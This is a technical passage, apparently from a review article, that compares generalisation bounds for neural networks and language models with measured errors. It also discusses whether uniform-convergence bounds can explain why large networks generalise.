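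A value below 1 is still a weak guarantee on a task with two labels. Lei and Xie do not report test errors, so the distance between bound and error is unknown. However, the constants in the formula give a gap of at least 0.12 on the MNIST task at 95% confidence, even for a network whose weights had not moved, so the formula can never guarantee an error below 12%.

The first term can grow with the width $m$. Lei and Xie argue that the initial neurons' combined output does not grow with width under Kaiming initialisation, which is true if the initial input weights have variance $2/m$. But Kaiming initialisation usually sets the variance to $2/d$, and the first term then adds about $4.8\sqrt{m/(dn)}$ to the bound on the gap. With $d = 1{,}024$ pixels, that is 0.01 at 64 neurons and 0.68 at 262,144.

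### Little movement or condensation

These bounds are small because training leaves the weights near an ordinary initialisation, whereas condensation from small initial weights requires the weights to move far from their initial values. In the phase diagram of Luo and colleagues, Kaiming initialisation lies in the linear regime, not the condensed one.

Measuring from the initial weights gains little if a network condensed from tiny ones. In the example with 1,000 neurons in four groups, 20 input dimensions and a path norm of 10, initial weights with a standard deviation of $10^{-4}$ would make $\kappa$ differ from 10 by less than 0.05. The new bound's extra constants then make it worse than the path-norm bound. With 10,000 inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere, it limits the complexity to 0.63, compared with 0.20 for the path-norm bound.

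Weight decay can condense a network that starts in the linear regime, but it also moves the neurons far from their initialisation. No known route to condensation gives a network both a small effective width and a small distance from initialisation.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, measured the total distance of the weights from their initial values in networks with four hidden layers. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this distance mostly stayed constant or fell as the width increased. It rose when they replaced more of the labels with random ones, as a measure of memorisation should.

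They also explain why bounds based on norms measured from zero must fail for wide networks. An untrained network does not depend on the data, so its training loss is within about $1/\sqrt n$ of its population risk. Yet under Xavier initialisation, the product of its squared Frobenius norms grows like $m^{D-2}$, so a bound based on that product far exceeds the actual gap when the network is wide.

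The distance grows with the sample size $n$, typically at a rate between $n^{0.25}$ and $n^{0.4}$. If that also holds for two-layer networks with stable output weights, a bound proportional to distance over $\sqrt n$ shrinks only like $n^{-0.25}$ to $n^{-0.1}$. Halving the bound would then require between 16 and about 1,000 times as much data.

The growth of the distance from initialisation with sample size matters more for deep networks. Nagarajan and Kolter prove a width-independent bound for linear networks of depth $D$ at distance $r$ from initialisation. It is of order $(r+1)^D/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend only on depth. With five layers and the measured growth rates, this expression increases with the sample size. They leave open whether a similar width-independent bound holds for ReLU networks.

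### Path norms of ImageNet classifiers

Until recently, nobody could evaluate path-norm bounds on standard image classifiers, because the theorems did not cover components such as max pooling (which passes on the largest of several values) and skip connections (which carry a layer's output past later layers). *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to these components. For networks without max pooling, one can compute the path norm in a single pass by replacing every weight with its absolute value and using an input of ones.

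For ResNet-18, trained on 1,268,355 ImageNet photographs, the bound on the expected gap in cross-entropy loss is about

$$0.060 \times \sqrt2 \times \text{path norm}.$$

The path-norm bound is informative only if the path norm is at most about 10. The actual path norm is $1.3\times10^{30}$, so the bound is around $10^{29}$, while the measured gap is of order 1. For ResNets with 34 or more layers, the path norm exceeded the largest number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent, about $3\times10^{38}$. The version of the bound for classification error is also uninformative for every choice of margin.

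The use of absolute values helps explain why these numbers are so large. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs with random weights of standard deviation $\sqrt{2/1000}$. The weighted sum stays moderate because positive and negative terms mostly cancel, but the absolute weights add up to about 36. Over 18 such layers, the path norm reaches $36^{18} \approx 10^{28}$. The bound allows for an input that activates every path at once with no cancellation.

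Merging condensed neurons would do little to lower the path norm, since it helps only where weights cancel. Removing weights is more effective. Gonon and colleagues repeatedly deleted the smallest weights of a ResNet-18 and retrained it. For the first 11 rounds, test accuracy was higher than the full network's. After 19 rounds, the path norm had fallen to about $10^{17}$. So good accuracy does not require a path norm of $10^{30}$, but the sparsest network's bound is still too large by about 16 orders of magnitude.

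A norm that takes the square root of the sum of squared path products, instead of the sum of their absolute values, is much smaller (250 for ResNet-18). Gonon and colleagues suggest looking for bounds based on such norms, but their theorem does not provide one.

### Do the bounds at least rank networks correctly?

A bound that is far too large can still be useful if it is larger for networks that generalise worse. Two large studies from 2020, by Jiang and colleagues and by Dziugaite and colleagues, compared complexity measures with the generalisation gaps of many trained networks. According to Gonon and colleagues, both found that the path norm correlates positively with the gap, while products of layer norms correlate negatively. A bound based on such a product therefore tends to be larger for networks that generalise better.

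Unlike the path norm, a product of norms treats each layer separately. Consider a two-layer network with two neurons. The first has an input weight vector of length $L$ and an output weight of zero, and the second has zero input weights and an output weight of $L$. The network outputs zero everywhere and its path norm is zero, but the product of its layers' Frobenius norms is $L^2$. Training settings that change such products without changing the function can therefore distort the ranking.

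The path norm's advantage is also unreliable. In the fully connected networks studied by Dziugaite and colleagues, it tracked the generalisation gap poorly as depth increased. Gonon and colleagues found that it also roughly increases with depth in pretrained ResNets, and that it shows no clear trend with the number of training images. A correlation across a set of networks also depends on which training settings vary, so it is weaker evidence than changing one setting while holding the others fixed.

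### Bounds for networks with noisy weights

A PAC-Bayes bound, like the one of Muthukumar and Sulam, limits the average error of networks drawn from a distribution $Q$ around the trained one. With a prior distribution $P$ and a loss between 0 and 1, the version stated by Bazinet and colleagues is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,L(f) \le \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\hat L(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

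The distance from initialisation appears here too. If $P$ adds normal noise of standard deviation $s$ to each initial weight, and $Q$ adds the same noise to each trained weight, the divergence is $r^2/(2s^2)$, where $r$ is the distance that training moved the weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used a bound of this type. Nagarajan and Kolter report that Dziugaite and Roy changed training to keep the bound small and obtained a non-vacuous value for the resulting network.

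The bound depends on how much noise the network tolerates in its weights. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, reducing the square-root term to 0.1 requires $s$ to be at least about $r/20$. In a network with 21,000 weights, the noise vector is then about seven times as long as the distance the weights moved during training. The bound can therefore be this small only if the network's predictions change little under perturbations much larger than the change made by training. This is possible because moving the weights in most random directions hardly affects the output.

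Merging condensed neurons can help considerably here, even though it leaves the distance unchanged. In the example with four groups, the sum of squared weights is 20 both before and after merging. If the prior is centred at zero, which is almost where such a network starts, and the noise is $s = 0.1$, the divergence is 1,000 and the square-root term is 0.22.

The merged network tolerates this noise fairly well because its neurons' weighted sums typically have size 0.35 for inputs spread over the unit sphere. In the wide network, the typical size is only 0.022, so noise of 0.1 switches neurons on and off almost at random. Averaging over a group of neurons then turns the group's kink into nearly a straight line. To match the merged network's signal-to-noise ratio, the wide network needs $s = 0.0063$, which raises the square-root term to 3.5. The term increases by a factor of $\sqrt{m/k}$, as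 in the parameter-counting and spectral bounds.

The result still applies only to the network with noise. Bounding the original network's error requires a further argument, such as the disagreement test described earlier.

### From parameters to bits

A description-length bound replaces the number of parameters with the number of bits in a compressed file. Before seeing the data, one fixes a compression format and gives each possible file of $b$ bits a share of the failure probability that shrinks roughly like $2^{-b}$. The union bound from the finite-class argument then holds for all files at once, and a model with a short file gets a better bound. For a loss between 0 and 1, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, write it as

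$$L(f) \le \hat L(f) + \sqrt{\frac{b\log 2 + 2\log b + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

A million parameters that share ten distinct values take far fewer bits to store than a million arbitrary ones, and weights that a short program can generate take almost none. As with other compression bounds, the guarantee covers the model recovered from the compressed file, not the original.

Ignoring the small terms, the formula allows one bit for every 35 examples at a gap of 0.1. A merged network easily meets this limit if it is narrow enough. However, the methods used for large models rely on low-rank updates and coarse rounding, not on finding aligned neurons.

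### Language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the first generalisation bounds for language models that are below the trivial level. The method trains a small set of parameters that a fixed random projection expands into low-rank changes to the initial weights. Low-rank changes alone left too many parameters, so the bound on the error rate was vacuous. Lotfi and colleagues point out a drawback of the extra compression, which is that the models with the best bounds produced ungrammatical text.

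Part of the problem was the small sample size, because the bound counted each document as one example. Lotfi and colleagues instead count tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model predicts. Tokens in a document are not independent. But given the preceding text, the difference between the loss on the next token and its expected value has mean zero. Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to sums of this kind, then gives a similar bound with the number of tokens as $n$. OpenWebText has 9 billion tokens, and the Amber data set has 1.2 trillion.

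This much data makes it possible to bound the error of ordinary pretrained models after rounding their weights. The error below is the share of next tokens that the model's top guess gets wrong.

| Model, two bits per weight | Bound | Penalty for model size (estimate) | Error on observed tokens (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 47.5% | 6 points | 41% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 58.3% | 20 points | 38% |

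The estimates assume that each compressed model takes exactly two bits per weight. The larger model predicts slightly better but has a worse bound, because its file is ten times as long. These bounds therefore favour the smaller model for a reason that has little to do with how well it predicts.

The guarantee is also narrower than an ordinary one, because it covers new next tokens drawn after contexts that occur in the data, averaged over those contexts, and not new documents. Lotfi and colleagues argue that it is still meaningful, because many continuations are plausible after most contexts. The bounds reflect more than short word patterns. On OpenWebText, a compressed GPT-2 has a bound of 7.6 bits per token, compared with 10.5 for the best Markov chain, which predicts from a fixed number of preceding tokens, and 15.6 for random guessing.

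The experiments with antibody sequences allow a direct comparison between the bound and the loss on held-out data. For a model with 94 million parameters, the bound is 1.62 bits per amino acid and the validation loss is about 1.0, after converting the reported loss to bits. For a model with 377 million parameters, the validation loss falls slightly to 0.93, while the bound rises to 2.41. For comparison, random guessing gives a loss of 4.86 bits.

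*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts active features in a dictionary of the model's internal features instead of bits. For GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.84 bits per token, compared with a measured loss of 7.37 and just below the 15.62 for random guessing. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 and is vacuous. The bound is somewhat better for Gemma-2B, at 13.60, compared with a measured loss of 6.43 and 17.97 for random guessing.

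### Fine-tuned models

The tightest bounds for language models apply to small changes to a model that already works. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study models that learn from automatically checked answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems or programs that must pass tests. The base model, Qwen3.5-4B, has about four billion parameters, but because it is fixed in advance, the bound counts only the bits needed to describe how training changes it.

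The method first trains a teacher model without tight limits on its size. A student then learns to imitate the teacher by adjusting only a few numbers, which are rounded to five levels. The bound does not depend on how the student is found, so the teacher's size does not loosen it.

Language models choose tokens at random, which complicates the argument because the probabilities depend on the model. Zhu and colleagues separate the randomness from the model. If $\ell_v$ is the model's score for token $v$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is, then choosing the token with the largest value of

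$$\ell_v/\tau + \xi_v$$

gives the right probabilities when the $\xi_v$ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution. The draws do not depend on the model, so one can treat them as part of the data. With $g$ answers per question, the penalty is $1 + 1/\sqrt g$ times the usual one, which is an increase of 12.5% for the 64 answers they use.

In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the resulting lower bounds on accuracy were 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's, so they certify an improvement on questions of the same kind. The penalty for model size was 7 to 8 points in the three domains with about 450,000 questions each. By the formula, this corresponds to a change of at most about one kilobyte. Without the teacher, the bounds were 15% lower on average.

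These figures compare the bound with accuracy on a sample of the training questions, so the 6 to 11 points measure the penalties, not the distance from test accuracy. The guarantee covers the rounded student, which keeps 84 to 97% of the teacher's performance. It also assumes that the base model is independent of the questions, which is false if any of these public questions were in the pretraining data.

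### Bounds and measurements together

The table lists each computed value next to the closest available measurement. Entries in bits are losses per token or per amino acid. Lower is better in every row except the last. The two rows from Bazinet and colleagues are the norm-based bounds mentioned earlier.

| Network and data | Bound | Measured | Model covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer ReLU, 64 to 262,144 neurons; MNIST, 1 against 7 | gap below 1 | no test error reported | original | Lei and Xie |
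| Two-layer ReLU, 64 to 131,072 neurons; CIFAR-10, airplane against automobile | gap below 1 | no test error reported | original | Lei and Xie |
| Convolutional network; MNIST | error above $10^8$% | 0.50% | original | Bazinet and colleagues |
| ResNet-18; CIFAR-10 | error above $10^{21}$% | 5.84% | original | Bazinet and colleagues |
| ResNet-18; ImageNet | gap about $10^{29}$ | gap of order 1 | original | Gonon and colleagues |
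| Sparse ResNet-18; ImageNet | gap about $10^{16}$ | gap of order 1 | sparse network | Gonon and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-7B; Amber | 47.5% wrong tokens | about 41% on observed tokens (estimate) | rounded to 2 bits | Lotfi and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-70B; Amber | 58.3% wrong tokens | about 38% on observed tokens (estimate) | rounded to 2 bits | Lotfi and colleagues |
| 94-million-parameter model; antibody sequences | 1.62 bits | about 1.0 bits on validation data | rounded weights | Lotfi and colleagues |
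| GPT-2 Small; 200,000 calibration samples | 14.84 bits | 7.37 bits | feature-based bound | *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned; four domains | accuracy at least 6 to 11 points below the measured value | accuracy on training questions | rounded student | Zhu and colleagues |

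## Can a bound on a class of functions explain why large networks generalise?

Several results suggest that a bound that has to hold for a whole class of functions may be uninformative even for a network that generalises well. This would be a more basic problem than most of the bounds compared above being far too large, which better proofs might fix.

### The random-label test

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on the CIFAR-10 training images with random labels, using the same settings as for the true labels. The table shows the results without weight decay or data augmentation.

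| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

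On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million images with random labels from 1,000 categories. Weight decay often made little difference. On CIFAR-10, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random labels when trained with it, although AlexNet did not.

A bound that takes the same value for true and random labels is too loose to be useful when a network can fit both. The small Inception network has a generalisation gap of 0.90 on random labels, so a valid bound must be at least 0.90 there. If the bound doesn't depend on the labels, it is also at least 0.90 for the true labels, where the gap is only 0.14. Bounds based on parameter counts or on the Rademacher complexity of the full class have this problem. As *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) points out, so do bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how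 much replacing one training example can change the trained model's loss.

Bounds that use the trained weights can be larger for random labels than for true ones, as they should be. In *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021), a network with normalised weights had much smaller margins after training on random labels than on true ones, which makes a bound based on these margins larger. The bound may still be vacuous for both.

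Label noise also limits how small a bound on the gap can be. If even the best possible classifier has an error rate of $q$, a network that fits its training data perfectly has a gap of at least $q$, however large the sample. This rules out bounds that shrink to zero, but if $q$ is 5%, a bound of 6% is still very informative. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, conclude that bounds on the gap must be vacuous for such networks, which is too strong in the sense of "vacuous" used here.

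### Could effective width tell the two apart?

With few input dimensions, it could. By the count derived earlier, networks with $k$ hidden neurons produce at most $(en/d)^{2kd}$ labellings of the sample. To produce all $2^n$ of them, they need

$$k \ge \frac{n\log 2}{2d\,\log(en/d)} ,$$

which is 25 neurons for 10,000 examples and 20 inputs. Networks with four neurons can produce at most $e^{1154}$ of the $e^{6931}$ labellings, so a network with an effective width of four has almost no chance of fitting random labels.

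When inputs have many dimensions, a small effective width is much weaker evidence against memorisation. According to *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (2020), Eric Baum observed in 1988 that about $n/d$ neurons are enough to memorise any two-class labelling of typical inputs. For 50,000 images with 3,072 numbers each, Baum's construction uses only 18 neurons. But for random labels and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, its weights add up to at least $n^2/\sqrt d$, more than $n$ times what a wider network needs. A small effective width is therefore better evidence against memorisation when the path norm is also moderate.

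A direct experiment would train the same network on true labels and on fixed random labels until it fits both, then count the groups at several tolerances. The closest existing studies give mixed evidence:

- Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks on between a sixteenth and all of CIFAR-10. The width needed to fit random labels grew roughly like $n^{0.4}$. Because the number of weights between two layers grows with the square of the width, this means that the parameter count grew almost in proportion to the sample. For true labels, the exponent was between 0.2 and 0.4. These are the widths at which training succeeded, which may be larger than the effective widths.
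- *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) switched off neurons one at a time until a prediction changed. For more than 90% of memorised examples, fewer than ten neurons were enough, while correctly labelled examples took many more. This suggests that wrong labels occupy neurons of their own, which would add to the effective width.
- Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, found the opposite trend. In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, more label noise left fewer independent neurons.

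Random variation between batches could plausibly explain the last result. If two neurons have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. Chen and colleagues show that this variation can move training towards such states, even where the training loss alone would make the neurons diverge. Noisy labels increase the variation. However, the result is evidence against effective width as a measure of memorisation only if the networks fitted the wrong labels, because a network that doesn't fit them doesn't need extra neurons.

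### A classifier whose errors are in the wrong place

The random-label test does not rule out uniform convergence over the networks that training returns on real data, which may form a much smaller class. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs an example in which uniform convergence fails even over such a restricted class.

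They first define the tightest possible bound of this kind. They take a collection of samples with total probability $1-\delta$ and restrict the class to the functions that training returns on those samples. The bound is the largest absolute difference between population risk and training loss for any function in the class and any sample in the collection. They choose the collection to make this bound as small as possible.

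The example is a linear classifier:

1. Each input has two parts. The first is $x_1 = 2yu$, where $y = \pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The second, $x_2$, is pure noise. It has $D$ independent normal coordinates with variance $32/D$, so its squared length is about 32.
2. Training starts from zero and takes one gradient step to increase the margins. This gives $w_1 = 2nu$ and $w_2 = \sum_i y_i x_{2,i}$, where $x_{2,i}$ is the noise in training input $i$.
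3. On a new example, the first part contributes exactly 4 to the margin. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$. If $D = 1{,}000\,n$, this is about 1, and the error rate is about 0.004%.
4. On a training example, $w_2$ contains that example's own noise, which adds about 32 to the margin. The total is about 36, so the training error is zero.
5. Now reverse the noise in every training input and keep the labels. The margins become about $4 - 32 = -28$, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

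The reversed sample has the same distribution as the original because normal noise is symmetric. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, both samples belong to the chosen collection at least half the time. For almost all such pairs, the classifier trained on the original sample has a population risk of at most some small $\epsilon$ but misclassifies every point in the reversed sample. The tightest uniform bound is therefore at least $1-\epsilon$, even though every classifier in the class can have a risk below $\epsilon$.

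The margin bound for linear functions fails here too. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt n$, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the margin is 36, so the complexity term $2BR/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ is about 1.9 for every sample size.

The failure is in the harmless direction, since the loss on the reversed sample is higher than the population risk. Nagarajan and Kolter note that their result does not apply to a truly one-sided bound. But Rademacher complexity cannot provide one, because a class of losses and its negative have the same complexity, so the bound covers both directions. A one-sided bound of $\epsilon$ holds for this class, but only because every function in the class has a risk below $\epsilon$, which is what the bound was supposed to prove.

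Uniform convergence can fail even when the effective width is small. Two ReLU neurons can compute any linear function, so this classifier has an effective width of at most two. Uniform convergence fails here because the input dimension $d$ exceeds the number of examples $n$. When $kd$ is well below $n$, allowing for logarithmic factors, the counting bound covers all networks with $k$ neurons, so no such counterexample can exist.

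Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The question matters for condensation because weight decay drove the neurons into tight groups in Xu and colleagues' experiments. In the linear example, however, penalising the norm would not remove the noise, because the trained classifier needs a weight vector of length only $\sqrt n/6$ to reach a training margin of 1, while a classifier that uses only $x_1$ needs one of length $\sqrt n/2$.

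Ordinary training can produce the same effect. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the resulting points, even though the new sample has the same distribution as the original.

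They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a simple overall decision boundary with many small irregularities near the training data. These irregularities hardly affect the test error, but they prevent uniform convergence. This is consistent with the classical theorem that a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem does not require uniform convergence to account for one algorithm's success on one distribution.

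### Bounding a simpler surrogate

In the linear example, setting $w_2$ to zero gives a classifier with few parameters, a small error and a good bound. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, build a general method on this idea. For any surrogate $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f)-\hat L(f)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[L(f)-L(g)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L(g)-\hat L(g)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat L(g)-\hat L(f)\big].$$

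Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the middle term, so only $g$ has to come from a small class. The surrogate $g$ may fit the training data worse than $f$ does, because the last term accounts for the difference.

One way to construct $g$ is to discard part of the data. Suppose the inputs are strings of 40 bits, and flipping every bit of an input also flips its label. A learning algorithm returns a classifier that labels every input correctly except the exact opposites of the training inputs. With 10,000 training examples, its error rate is below $10^{-8}$. But it mislabels almost all of the sample of opposites, so uniform convergence fails as before.

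Negrea and colleagues replace this classifier with a random one, obtained by redrawing the first few bits of every training input and retraining. On average, the random classifier has the same population risk as the original, so the first term is zero. Its errors are no longer all at the opposites of the training inputs, and uniform convergence holds for the class of these random classifiers. With 25 of the 40 bits redrawn, their theorem bounds the original classifier's expected gap by about 0.002.

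They also apply the method to linear regression with more parameters than examples, where the surrogate is the solution the same algorithm would find if the labels had no noise. In both cases, bounding the other terms requires detailed knowledge of the data distribution. The reply shows that uniform convergence can be part of an explanation, but doesn't provide a bound one could compute for an ordinary trained network.

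For a condensed network, the merged network could serve as the surrogate. This adds nothing to the counting bound for $k$ neurons if merging is exact, but it becomes useful when neurons are only nearly aligned. Their small deviations may produce the irregularities that Nagarajan and Kolter describe, and merging removes deviations that differ within a group. The number of groups times the input dimension must still be well below $n$, and the merged network must have nearly the same losses as the original on training and new data.

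Merging does not remove noise that all the neurons in a group share. In the linear example, the noise is part of the direction both neurons share, so the merged network would contain all of it.

Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different initial weights on the same labels. The networks mostly agreed on new images when the labels were true, but became confident and disagreed strongly when the labels were random. A bound based on disagreement with a separately trained surrogate would therefore be large for a memorising network, as it should be.

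### No bound is tight for every algorithm

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) examines whether any formula can accurately estimate the population risk from the training sample, the trained function and the function class. It calls a bound uniformly tight if the bound is close to the population risk for every learning algorithm and every distribution. Its negative results hold even for distributions that some function in the class labels perfectly.

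Suppose the class has VC dimension $v$ and the sample has $n \le v/2$ examples. Take $v$ points on which the class can produce every labelling, make them equally likely, and choose the true labelling at random. At least half of the points are missing from the sample, which carries no information about their labels. An algorithm that fits the sample and guesses the rest is wrong on about half of the missing points, so its error rate is at least 1/4. In another case, an algorithm might always return one fixed function that happens to be the true labelling, and so have no error. Both algorithms can return the same function on the same sample, in which case the formula gives the same estimate for both and must be wrong by at least 1/8 for one of them. By the theorem, such errors occur with probability close to one half, and not just for a few contrived distributions.

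A formula may also use a full description of the learning algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues prove that even then, if the algorithm learns some part of a rich class well, no formula can estimate its error accurately on every distribution. In one example, with 11 possible labels and algorithms that favour a particular set of linear functions over a finite field, no estimate is within about 0.45 of the true error more than 60% of the time. Choosing between the two possible error rates by coin flip achieves 50%.

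These theorems do not show that any particular bound is loose for a particular network and data set, and they do not cover testing on held-out data. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of overparameterisation may not fit every relevant case and that uniform tightness may not be necessary. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound specify the distributions or algorithms for which they expect it to be tight.

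For condensed networks, the counting bound with a union over widths fits this advice. It can be useful for networks with few groups, although it is not uniformly tight.

### Why the data have to be simple too

Good generalisation requires a low training loss as well as a small gap. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate the difference between a small gap and good generalisation with functions from $\{0,\dots,18\}$ to itself. Suppose $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. The obvious guess, $f(x)=x$, fits these values, and so does $f(x)=x^3-4x^2-6x+9$, calculated modulo 19, which gives $f(0)=9$. The two functions belong to different classes of 361 functions each, so the finite-class bound is the same for both classes and can't be used to tell which will fit further data.

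One proposed answer is that a learner should favour short programs, which may use any information the learner already has. In theory, another predictor can outperform this learner only to the extent that that predictor's code already contains information about the data. The ideal version of the learner is not computable, so this result describes a limit of learning rather than a bound for a given network.

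Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explaining generalisation by the simplicity of an individual trained model. The classical theorems link generalisation to the size of a class, and a small class may consist entirely of complicated functions. Effective width can meet this objection because the union bound over widths ties the count $k$ to a class. It remains an assumption that real data can be fitted with few groups.

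Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, make this assumption explicit. They consider two-layer networks with all weights between $-1$ and 1. Suppose some network with $k_0$ hidden neurons classifies every possible example correctly with a margin of at least $c$. Then, for ReLU neurons, any network of width $m > k_0$ that minimises the training loss has an error rate of at most order

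$$\frac{k_0}{cm} + \frac{d\,(k_0+c)\sqrt{\log(4d)}}{c\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The required number of examples depends on the width needed to fit the data, not on the width of the trained network. A network of width $m$ has room for about $m/k_0$ copies of the narrow network of width $k_0$, and these copies multiply the margins by $m/k_0$. The limit on the weights lets the path norm grow at most in proportion to $m$, so the ratio of norm to margin need not grow with width.

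The result applies even if the trained network does not condense. It also passes the random-label test, because no network, however wide, can predict random labels on new data. But the bound is loose. With $k_0 = 4$, $d = 20$ and $c = 1$, bringing the middle term down to 0.1 takes about 4.4 million examples, ignoring constants, compared with about 344,000 for the counting bound with four neurons. Yu and colleagues also prove that, for some distributions, a sample smaller than order $k_0$ leads to poor generalisation. The theorem assumes that training finds a network whose loss is close to the minimum, and ordinary training does not limit each weight to 1.

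### Does gradient descent matter?

Another explanation, called the volume hypothesis, is that most weight settings that fit real data also generalise. One can test it by drawing random weights until they fit the training data, a method called Guess and Check. Experiments have given conflicting results. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chiang and colleagues found that Guess and Check generalised about as well as gradient descent, while Peleg and Hein found that it generalised worse, especially in wide networks.

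Alexander and colleagues settle the question for matrix factorisation with a low-rank target, a task that includes the matrix completion described earlier. They prove that Guess and Check gets worse as the width grows, until it does no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. The result covers linear, tanh and other antisymmetric activations. In the linear case, this happens because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices are almost independent normal variables, so the observed measurements give almost no information about the others. Gradient descent from small initial weights, by contrast, is known to generalise well on this task.

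By contrast, increasing the depth of linear networks with suitably normalised random weights improves generalisation under Guess and Check, which becomes perfect in the limit of infinite depth. A product of many random matrices tends to have one dominant singular value, so random deep networks are biased towards low rank even without training.

The volume of good solutions therefore cannot explain generalisation in wide networks, and the explanation has to include how training arrives at one solution that fits rather than another. This need not conflict with singular learning theory, in which a Bayesian learner favours solutions with a low learning coefficient. That result holds for a fixed network as the sample grows, while Alexander and colleagues fix the sample and let the width grow.
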